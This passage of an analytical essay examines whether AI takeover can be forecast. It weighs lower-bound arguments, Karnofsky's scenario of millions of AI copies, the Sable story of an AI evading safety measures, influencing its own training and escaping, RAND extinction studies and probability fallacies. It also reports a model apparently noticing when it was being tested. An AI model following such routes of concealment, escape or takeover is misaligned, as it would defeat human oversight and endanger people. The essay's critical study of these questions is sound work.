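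An early commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected to its airport example, arguing that we can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it even when no intelligence is involved. We can't calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, for example, but we know that gravity will bring it to the hole.

Other readers replied that the two forecasts rest on different knowledge. Someone who knew the chance of each bounce in a pinball machine could work out from those chances alone that the ball would reach the bottom. But as the RandomBlue example shows, a human's move-by-move guesses about Deep Blue are not enough to forecast the result. The human also has to know that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it.

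The psychologist William James described another difference in *The Principles of Psychology*, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go around it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds another way. With the filings, James wrote, "the path is fixed; whether it reaches the end depends on accidents", whereas Romeo's goal is fixed and his path can change indefinitely.

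If James is right, a single barrier is much weaker protection against a planner than against a pinball, but the planner may still fail to get through. James also imagines a frog at the bottom of a pail of water, with an upturned jar blocking its way to the surface. The frog searches until it finds its way down and around the rim. If someone had sealed the jar, the frog would have drowned, however well it searched. The forecast that a superior planner will succeed assumes that some route to its goal is open.

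Another reader thought the airport forecast was correct but unremarkable, because the same kind of forecast can be made about a thermostat. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature weeks ahead without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader argued that outcomes are predictable for thermostats, drivers and chess champions alike because each adjusts its actions to produce them.

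If so, outcome forecasts don't need any special theory of intelligence, which makes them more credible. The thermostat example also shows when they fail. If the night is cold enough and someone leaves a window open, the heater will run constantly and the room will still get colder. The forecaster therefore needs to know both the thermostat's target and whether the heater is strong enough for the conditions. An AI that was taking over would also face deliberate opposition from people, which a thermostat doesn't face from the weather.

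Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use examples that involve no agent. The introduction to their book, quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, compares easy predictions about the future to knowing that a lottery ticket will lose or that an ice cube will melt in hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will go, but almost all possible paths end with melted ice.

This argument differs from the one about Kasparov. Ice melts because nearly every path leads there, so no one has to choose the path. Against a strong opponent, most of the moves Kasparov could make over a whole game would not lead to a win, and he wins by finding the ones that do. Someone who forecasts a takeover might rely on either argument, but each needs its own support. Physicists have good reasons for their claim about the paths of molecules. Nobody has a comparable way to count the paths the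 world might take after someone builds a superintelligence, so anyone who says that nearly all of them end in takeover has to argue for it.

### When the goal is unknown

The rules of chess set the players' goal, but a forecaster may not know an AI system's goal. Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, insist on this. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes their view that engineers grow AI systems without understanding what is inside them, and that "You don't get what you train for." If they are right, a forecaster who knows what a system was trained to do still doesn't know what goal it will pursue.

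In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky and the researcher Marcello Herreshoff suggested that people might predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. That was reasonable for Deep Blue, whose programmers had written its goal into the code. Inspection is much harder for modern systems because, as the reviewer for Lawfare notes, nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviours they produce.

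Arbital suggests looking at what the agent has achieved in the past and guessing that it wants more of the same. This works well for an agent that has been free to do as it likes. An AI that has only worked under supervision might have helped its users because it wanted to or because its supervisors would have allowed nothing else, and its record would be the same either way.

If the AI's goal is unknown, we can forecast only that it will get whatever it is aiming for, which doesn't by itself imply a takeover. To forecast a takeover, Yudkowsky and others add a premise called instrumental convergence, that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Arbital illustrates it with a giant alien machine. Someone who found superconducting cables inside could infer that they were there to carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, a forecaster may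 be more confident about an agent's strategies than about its goals.

This partly answers the objection, but a driver who needs fuel usually buys it rather than seizing the refinery. Whether an AI would take control of the world to get what it needs depends on how much it wants and what it could get by cooperating. The comparison with Stockfish has no bearing on either question, so using it to forecast a takeover, and not just a victory in some contest, requires a separate argument about goals.

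### No record of takeovers

People don't need to know how Kasparov wins to be confident that he can beat ordinary masters, because they have seen his record, as the reader who brought up the thermostat also pointed out. Dennett likewise thought that we start by assuming a chess computer plays rationally and lower our estimate when its play reveals flaws. No AI system has ever taken over the world, or tried to with the abilities people worry about, so there are no results to learn from.

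A defender of the forecast can reply that we can sometimes judge competence at a task without a record of that exact task. The passenger can expect to reach the airport without ever having been in this friend's car, because the friend seems capable and people drive to airports every day. Similarly, an AI that was better than any human at science, persuasion, strategy and computer security would probably also be better at combining them.

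That is reasonable evidence, but weaker than our evidence about Kasparov or the friend. People know how airport drives usually go because they are so common, but nobody knows how much skill a takeover requires. We therefore can't say how far above human level an AI would need to be.

The definition of "superintelligence" can also hide this gap. If the word means a system that is better than humanity at steering the world, then it is almost true by definition that a superintelligence would win, just as the better chess player usually wins. But a system that beats people on every test they can set may not be better at steering the world, and the comparison with Stockfish assumes that it would be.

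The third condition, fit, raises the same problem. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. Stockfish is skilled only at chess, whereas a takeover would require skill in a domain without such fixed limits. Yudkowsky's own example of that domain, in which someone sends the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century, assumes that the winner knows laws of nature that the loser does not.

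More intelligence might also make little difference in such a domain. In the comments on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the version of titotal's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader argues that the world is so uncertain that being smarter helps only on average, over a very long time, and might not decide a single struggle for world domination. A brilliant meteorologist, for example, could hardly beat an amateur at forecasting the weather a year ahead.

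A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C all winter without forecasting the weather, because it responds to each change as it happens. Similarly, a planner that can observe and correct course doesn't need to predict events a year ahead. But this argument works only if mistakes are small enough to correct. If an early failure would get the AI shut down, it has no chance to respond, and the outcome depends more on luck.

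### What the argument leaves open about outlines

Vinge's principle rules out forecasts of exact paths, and the three conditions support forecasts of outcomes, but neither settles whether a forecaster can know the main stages in between. The principle holds because anyone who knew all of Deep Blue's moves could copy them. Knowing that Deep Blue will probably win material and then simplify into an endgame doesn't enable anyone to play like Deep Blue, so the principle doesn't show that such knowledge is impossible. The Stockfish reply is therefore no reason to avoid rough descriptions of a takeover, though people who give it sometimes treat it as one.

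The passenger on the way to the airport can foresee much of the journey. The car will keep to the roads, it will probably join a motorway, and the driver will spend the last few minutes looking for the right terminal. The passenger can predict this from knowing about cities and airports, not from trusting the driver. A passenger who had never seen a city or an airport could be just as sure of arriving but have no idea what would happen on the way.

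Some stages of a takeover might also depend mainly on people, whom forecasters understand much better than they understand a superintelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the need for speed, low costs and resistance to jamming pushes armies towards weapons that work with less and less human control. A forecaster could misjudge that trend, but can assess it without having to out-think a superior planner.

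## The view that a rough outline of a takeover can be credible

People who defend outlines of a takeover start from a plan that humans can already describe and argue that a better planner would do at least as well. They don't claim to know what a superintelligence would think of. Yudkowsky reasons this way in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He describes one way a powerful AI might do it and calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a real superintelligence should be at least that dangerous.

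An amateur watching Stockfish can reason in the same way. If the amateur sees that Stockfish can force checkmate in three moves, they can be almost certain that it will win, though it may play different moves if it has found a quicker mate.

### The lower-bound argument

Applied to takeover, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasters know of a plan that would succeed with probability q.
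2. A superior planner would be in the position that the plan assumes, with at least the same resources.
3. The planner could find this plan and judge how well it would work.
4. So if the planner tried to take over, its chance of success would be at least q.

The conclusion follows even if we can't guess what a better plan would be, because the planner can always fall back on the known plan and would choose another only if it looked better.

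The words "if the planner tried" matter. The argument is about ability, so a forecast of takeover also needs the probability that an AI in that position would make the attempt:

P(takeover) ≥ P(attempt) × q

If q is 30% and the chance of an attempt is 10%, the chance of takeover is at least 3%. Someone who thinks no AI would ever attempt a takeover can accept any value of q.

### How well anyone can estimate q

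In the chess example, q is close to 1 because the amateur can check every legal reply to the three moves. Nobody can check a takeover plan that thoroughly. Yudkowsky's example relies on a technology that nobody has built, and he supports it with analyses of what is physically attainable. If those analyses are right, the technology is possible, but the whole plan's chance of success could still be 50% or 0.1%, and a lower bound of 0.1% would worry few people.

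Forecasters are also likely to overestimate q because they present the plan they think is most likely to work. Suppose a group thinks of twenty plans that each have a 5% chance of working, and it overestimates some and underestimates others. It will present the plan with the highest estimate, perhaps 15%, which is probably one it has overestimated.

It is also easy to overlook the condition attached to a probability. If a forecaster thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being sound, and a 60% chance of working if it is sound but none if it isn't, then q is 30%. People who say that a plan "would probably work" often mean the 60%, which assumes the plan is sound.

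Some critics think an AI would never be in the position a plan assumes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes their view that humans control several checkpoints: a superintelligence would depend on people for resources, it would need a fully automated economy and access to weapons of mass destruction, and people could shut it down. The paper argues that this is unconvincing because a superintelligence could manipulate people, hack into systems and prepare for a shutdown in advance. But each of these replies adds a step that might fail. An AI that depends on people for electricity might persuade them to keep supplying it, and q has to include the chance that it could do so.

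### Finding a plan and judging it

A superior planner could find any plan that humans have published by reading it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues similarly that if a person can think of switching off a misbehaving AI, an AI smarter than any person would think of it too, and prepare. That is a good reason not to rely on surprise, but it doesn't show that the AI's preparations would work, since knowing about a defence doesn't guarantee being able to defeat it.

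Judging whether a plan would work may be harder than inventing one. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a reply to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, concludes that an agent can't easily get better at prediction on its own. If so, an AI might be far better than people at inventing plans but only slightly better at predicting how governments would react to them.

A planner that misjudges plans might abandon a good one for a worse one that looks better. Suppose its estimate of any plan's chance can be wrong by up to e in either direction, and it picks the plan with the highest estimate. It will rate the known plan at q − e or higher, so it will also rate the plan it picks at q − e or higher. That plan's true chance is then at least:

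q − 2e

If q is 40% and the errors are at most 5 percentage points, the planner's chance is at least 30%. If the errors can be as large as 20 points, the lower bound falls to zero, and the argument no longer shows that the planner has any chance at all.

A planner doesn't need the best possible plan. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking* includes a mock argument that Hitler could never have won the war, because supplying an army in North America would have meant solving optimization problems for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Armies get by with supply lines that are good enough. This is a fair answer to the objection that planning is too hard to compute, but it doesn't help a planner that lacks evidence about how people will respond.

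Recent progress in mathematics supports the premise about finding plans much more than the premise about judging them. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

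*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A proof is the ideal case, because a failed attempt does no harm and the checker shows that it failed. Nobody can test a takeover plan this way, and an AI caught trying one might not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky's less direct worry is that AI research can also be tested, so systems that are good at it might build successors that are good at much else.

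Williams thinks this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) finds the result mildly reassuring because superhuman research arrived before AI systems could act independently across the real world. Snider calls this order lucky and admits that nobody planned it.

### Defenders who have read the plan

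A plan's chance of success depends on what its opponents expect. If a plan relies on a security flaw and someone publishes the plan, engineers may fix the flaw. The plan might have had a 30% chance of success before publication and almost none afterwards, so it would no longer support a lower bound of 30%.

A theorem in game theory shows how much it can matter to know an opponent's strategy. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, defines a superhuman AI as one that outperforms a representative human in at least one game, that the human never outperforms in any game, and whose play experts never judge to be below average. Ismail then makes three assumptions:

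- **Access.** The human can read and copy the AI's program, and so knows its strategy throughout the game.
- **Rationality.** The human chooses the most profitable response to that strategy.
- **Freedom of the Mind.** The AI can't copy the human's brain or otherwise predict what the human will do.

Under these assumptions, Ismail proves that no superhuman AI can exist. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop. The total payoff grows each time someone continues. A player who expects the other to stop next does better by stopping first, so by reasoning backwards from the last turn, two perfectly rational players would stop at once. In experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue for a while and earn more. The proof runs as follows:

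1. Suppose that a superhuman AI exists, and consider its strategy in a long centipede game.
2. If it is more than 75% likely to stop on the first turn, it earns too little. In a game with ten turns, it would average less than 4.5 points, and Ismail counts anything under 5 as below average. A superhuman AI never plays below average, so it must continue at least a quarter of the time.
3. The human reads the AI's strategy and chooses the best response to it, which the AI can't foresee.
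4. The human therefore earns more than the AI, whichever of them goes first.
5. But by definition, no human outperforms a superhuman AI in any game. This is a contradiction, so no such AI exists.

The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI that won every war and every election would not count as superhuman if someone who had read its program could beat it at the centipede game. The assumption of rationality is also very strong for complicated games. People don't learn how to beat Stockfish by reading its code, although someone with a copy that always gave the same replies could try different lines until they found a win, then repeat it in the real game.

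The theorem is more useful for showing what happens when its assumptions fail. Ismail notes that a human without access to the AI's strategy has to guess it and respond to the guess. The guess may be wrong, so the AI may be superhuman after all. The theorem also fails if the AI can predict what the human will do.

Reading a takeover plan gives people access to the AI's strategy only if the AI uses that plan. An AI that knew they had read it could choose a different one. It could also read what people had published about their defences, which would give it some of the access that Ismail allows only the human. AI companies do have an advantage, because they can run copies of a model in thousands of simulated situations and see what it does, but this advantage shrinks if the model can tell a simulation from the real thing. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* links to a news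 report that Anthropic's Claude 3 seemed to notice when researchers were testing it.

Some defenders have begun to prepare for an AI takeover. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three emergency measures: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools built to fight the rogue system. The first two would seriously harm the people they were meant to save, so a government might hesitate until it was too late. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a more hopeful RAND paper on protecting infrastructure from a superintelligence,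 and points out that such defences would also work against criminals or states that used an obedient AI to seize power.

A takeover plan becomes less likely to happen once it is published, and how much less depends on what it relies on. If it relies on a software flaw, engineers can fix the flaw in days. Stopping companies from giving AI systems more and more work is much harder when this is profitable, even if everyone has read that it is dangerous. A rough outline that relies on incentives may therefore keep most of its probability after publication, while a detailed plan loses nearly all of it.

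### Several hundred million workers

The best-known rough outline of a takeover is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside whether AI systems would want to do this, and asks readers to suppose that for some strange reason people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity.

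The usual argument is that a superintelligence would invent weapons and strategies beyond human imagination. Karnofsky thought many readers would find this convincing, but that the danger didn't depend on it, because AIs no cleverer than people could also take over if there were enough of them.

His numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power it would take to build and run an AI that could do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Karnofsky assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036. Training it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. The computing power that trained the AI could then run it for:

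10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's comparisons, this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies on the same machines, until there were billions of copies.

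The estimate is rough. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same amount of computing power for training, there would be 30 million copies. He notes that using her central figures throughout would give more copies, not fewer, because training would take more computing power. One reader objected that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the AI. The reply in the comments was that investors would easily provide the same amount again once they saw what the system could do.

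People could still try to switch the machines off. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would mostly behave well until they had somewhere to operate that people couldn't shut down. They might get this by recruiting human allies or by hiding their activity on a company's servers. He compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together. A reader replied that the comparison favours the defenders, because a civil war divides people while an AI takeover would threaten nearly all of them. The reader admitted that humanity has a poor record of working together on global problems.

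Karnofsky's outline avoids the worst difficulty with q, which is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could invent. It relies instead on what large, organized groups of skilled people can do, which people know a good deal about. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Most people would take that threat seriously without knowing the plan. Still, nobody has seen such a contest, and 300 million copies of one mind would be easier to coordinate than 300 million different people, but if one copy had a blind spot, they might all have it.

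His picture of AI with roughly human abilities in every field does not match current models well. Claude can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while Williams suggests that similar models may struggle to plan a wedding. Assuming human-level ability therefore underestimates AI at mathematics and may still overestimate its ability to run a secret organization. Developers have also learned that models do better when they reason at length before answering, which takes more computing power. If each copy needs ten times as much reasoning to do a day's work, the same hardware supports a tenth as many workers.

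Karnofsky had to speculate about AI systems breaking into computers, but 80,000 Hours can now cite Anthropic's report on disrupting the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. People started that campaign, so it is evidence of AI systems' capabilities but not of what they would choose to do.

### The Sable story

The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much more detailed. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and sets it to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable develops ways of thinking that Galvanic's safety measures don't detect, and influences its own further training. It escapes the company's control and gains resources while hiding what it is. Later it causes a global pandemic, and eventually it becomes superintelligent and humanity dies out.

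Yudkowsky and Soares chose the route partly because they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They could have skipped straight to superintelligence by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. They consider that entirely plausible, but thought readers would find it less believable. The story illustrates the lower-bound argument that if Sable can win slowly, by means readers understand, it should also be able to win by faster means they don't.

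The story can serve this purpose only if the slow route would have a good chance of working, and its authors don't estimate that chance. They call the route arbitrary, but in their list of questions about the story they describe the ending as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". Finding the escape far-fetched is therefore no objection to that guess, though readers haven't been given a reason to accept it either.

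A video retelling of the story changes several of Sable's abilities. In AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the retelling, the video's makers explain that some changes were for simplicity, since they had only 40 minutes, and others made Sable more like current AI systems:

| Sable in the book | Sable in the retelling |
|---|---|
| Reasons mostly in long lists of numbers that people can't read | Reasons in tokens, the pieces of text that current language models use |
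| Runs as one mind across 200,000 processors | Runs as many separate copies |
| Subtly influences how Galvanic's training will change it | Retrains itself directly |

The book's Sable also thinks a great deal, producing more than a trillion of these lists in sixteen hours. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all. The retelling condenses this as well.

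AI in Context made these changes to show that a dangerous situation might not require any major breakthrough in how AI systems work. This helps the lower-bound argument, because forecasters know more about current systems than about imaginary ones. But it makes only the opening of the scenario more credible, since a reader can find a Sable that reasons in tokens plausible and still doubt that it could escape, stay hidden and defeat humanity.

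In the book's original story, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract too much attention. The retelling left this out, partly to keep Sable similar to current AIs, but Claude has now helped to find a proof, which Alpöge announced. This is mild evidence against the story's suggestion that an AI would hide such an ability. The evidence is only mild because nobody would have noticed a model that found a proof and didn't reveal it.

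### RAND's search for a route to extinction

By contrast, the RAND study started from the hypothesis that no conclusive extinction scenario exists. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They considered how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, and asked in each case whether anyone would survive.

Extinction is a very demanding standard. Vermeer calculates that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team, which found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The team couldn't decide whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. They judged deliberate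 heating of the planet a true extinction threat, but thought it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

The team also identified four things an AI would need for any of these routes: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. They concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail.

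In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, asked why an advanced AI should limit itself to three routes that a human team had chosen. It also objected to treating extinction as the target, arguing that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI that had gained control could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

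The second objection is correct, because takeover doesn't require extinction. An AI that kept people alive to maintain its machines wouldn't need to run without human help, so at least one of RAND's four requirements doesn't apply to takeover. The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded as well as to the bombing. One reader also complained that the reply never offered a concrete strategy that RAND had missed.

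How much the RAND team's difficulties show depends on how likely the team was to find a workable plan if there was one. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that a workable plan exists, and the team finds nothing. If the team had a 90% chance of finding any such plan, the belief should fall to:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If the team had a 10% chance, the belief should fall only to 47%. Three capable researchers might be close to the first case for plans that use well-understood means, such as existing nuclear weapons. For plans that depend on discoveries nobody has made, they are much closer to the second.

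Mathematicians looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years before a better search found one. Few people expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz reports that forecasts on the site Metaculus still pointed to 2035 just before the announcement, though some were out of date. But one success doesn't show that better searchers usually find what people have missed. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis was true, and the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo was working on a separate proof without AI. Nobody has similar grounds for thinking that a hidden route to takeover exists.

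If people can describe a good takeover plan, a better planner's chance of success is at least as high as that plan's. But if they can't describe one, that doesn't set an upper limit on its chance, because a better planner could find a plan they missed.

### "Could", not "will"

The lower-bound argument supports claims of the form "an AI with these abilities, in this position, could take over in roughly this way". Karnofsky's outline is a reasonable candidate because it relies on abilities that people understand and on companies running large numbers of AI systems. Companies would run them because they are useful, and reading his essay won't change that. The claim is only as strong as the estimate of q, and nobody has a precise estimate.

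The argument gives a reason to expect that an AI wouldn't follow the outline, because it would drop that plan once it found one it judged better. An AI slightly better at planning than the forecasters might well use a plan they had thought of, or one like it, but a far better planner probably wouldn't. As the AI's planning ability increases, the outline therefore becomes a worse guide to what the AI would do, even though it becomes a safer lower bound on what the AI could do.

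Defenders who treat an outline of a takeover as a prediction may protect the wrong things. Blocking the route it describes is still worthwhile because a weaker AI might otherwise use it, but a stronger AI may have other routes. Measures that would interfere with many routes, such as keeping the ability to shut AI systems down, depend less on guessing the right plan.

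## The view that takeover stories are too detailed to be likely or too vague to test

Some sceptics give takeover stories little credence, however plausible they sound. They say a detailed story is unlikely to come true because too many of its details could be wrong. If its author replies that the details don't matter, they ask what the author is still predicting and how anyone could find out if the prediction was false.

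An author can't satisfy these sceptics just by changing the amount of detail. The more a claim says about what will happen, the easier it is to test, but the more ways it can be false. Popper regarded this as a general feature of scientific theories. A forecast that AI will take over some day has few details that could be wrong, but it is very hard to test.

### Why detail persuades

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another considered a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. Relations could be suspended with or without an invasion, so the first event must be at least as probable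 as the second. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second.

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman published these results and called the error the conjunction fallacy. People commit it when they judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events in it. Their explanation was that people naturally ask how likely an effect is, given its cause. A break in relations would be quite likely if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and thinking of this leads people to raise their estimate of the chance that both events happen.

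In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky discusses the same experiment and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Sceptics can ask the same about the Sable story.

The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. Reading about Poland may have led some analysts to overestimate. Or the others may have estimated too low because they never thought of an invasion, in which case the story corrected an oversight. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but thought they could be highly misleading as the main way of estimating probabilities.

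They also described a bias that could make people underestimate takeover. People who judge by scenarios tend to rate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps as more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. If there are many unlikely routes to takeover, readers may overestimate the probability of each story they hear and still underestimate the total probability of takeover.

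People are less likely to judge a specific case more common than the general one when they estimate counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the men who met both conditions. When students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. Someone who has just read a takeover story could similarly imagine 100 possible futures, count those that include a takeover, and then count how many of those follow the story.

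### Lists and imagined futures

A plain list of possibilities can also raise people's estimates. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler report that people judge a hypothesis more probable when someone "unpacks" it into the particular ways it could be true, and less probable when someone unpacks the alternative. For example, people assign a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from natural causes, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

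People might be treating the list as a hint that those causes are common. To rule this out, the researchers had each person take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. Nobody could take a telephone number as a hint, but the estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100%.

A list of ten ways AI could take over will therefore probably raise readers' estimates of the risk, even if it tells them nothing new, while a list of ten ways people could prevent a takeover will probably lower them.

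Detailed scenarios can mislead experts too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political forecasts for many years, had experts explore scenarios in which Canada broke up, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta then considering joining the United States. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), reports that the exercise led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. It had the most effect on specialists in the topic whom Tetlock classed as "foxes", meaning people who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, tended to dismiss the odd scenarios and so avoided the error. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow likewise found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject suggestions that history could easily have gone differently.

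This should worry people who study takeover, because many of them are open-minded specialists who spend much of their time imagining scenarios. But *Better forecasting* reports that in a later forecasting tournament, training in the use of scenarios improved forecasters' accuracy by about 10%, roughly as much as training in probability did. The scenario training taught people to consider more possible futures and to check that the probabilities of competing outcomes didn't add up to more than 100%. Imagining scenarios may harm forecasts mainly when forecasters skip that check.

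### Ten steps and three routes

A ten-step story with an 80% chance at each step has about an 11% chance overall. That figure is an upper limit on the chance of takeover only if takeover requires all ten steps and each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened.

Steps often depend on a common cause, and people can easily forget to allow for it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments are competent at controlling AI and a 50% chance that they are not. If they are incompetent, each of ten steps towards takeover has a 96% chance. If they are competent, each has a 64% chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true should give any single step an 80% chance, but the chance of all ten is:

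0.5 × 0.96^10 + 0.5 × 0.64^10 ≈ 34%

This is three times 11%. Once nine steps have happened, governments are almost certainly incompetent, so the tenth step has a 95% chance of happening.

Takeover might also happen by more than one route. If there are three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%

This figure is lower if the routes share a common cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI wants power, all three routes require this, and each then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^3), or 17.5%. So someone who defends a long story by saying that its steps are correlated should also ask whether the alternative routes are correlated.

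Small errors also add up when a forecaster combines many routes to takeover. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance by intuition, but with ten independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% if each has a 5% chance and under 10% if each has a 1% chance.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* argues that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can produce estimates that are much too low. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination, which he later did.

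Yudkowsky identifies three common errors in this kind of estimate:

- **Too little updating.** People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. If Trump had won four stages, Silver's picture of Republican voters was probably wrong, and the remaining stages were likelier than they had seemed.
- **Missing routes.** The outcome may not require every stage on the list.
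- **Middling numbers.** People are reluctant to give a stage a probability near 0% or 100%, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should estimate probabilities this way, but one example is weak support for such a broad rule, especially since he chose it after Trump had started winning. More than a dozen other prominent Republicans sought that nomination and failed. If someone had used a list of stages to give each of them a 2% chance, the estimates would have looked quite accurate.

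Yudkowsky also criticized an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed the earlier stages had succeeded, and that he thought one route was much likelier than any other. He also asked for more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. A reader defended Yudkowsky on how much success at early stages should raise the estimates for later ones. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the reader argued, something surprising must have happened, such as cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, and that would make nearly all the later stages likelier too.

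### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate of takeover risk comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by a philosopher who was then at Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, by which he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true:

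| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
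| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Takeover happens at the fifth premise, so his figures imply about a 5.4% chance of it. The premises don't specify which company builds the system or how it defeats people, so each could come true in many ways. The complaint about detail therefore applies much less to this list than to the Sable story.

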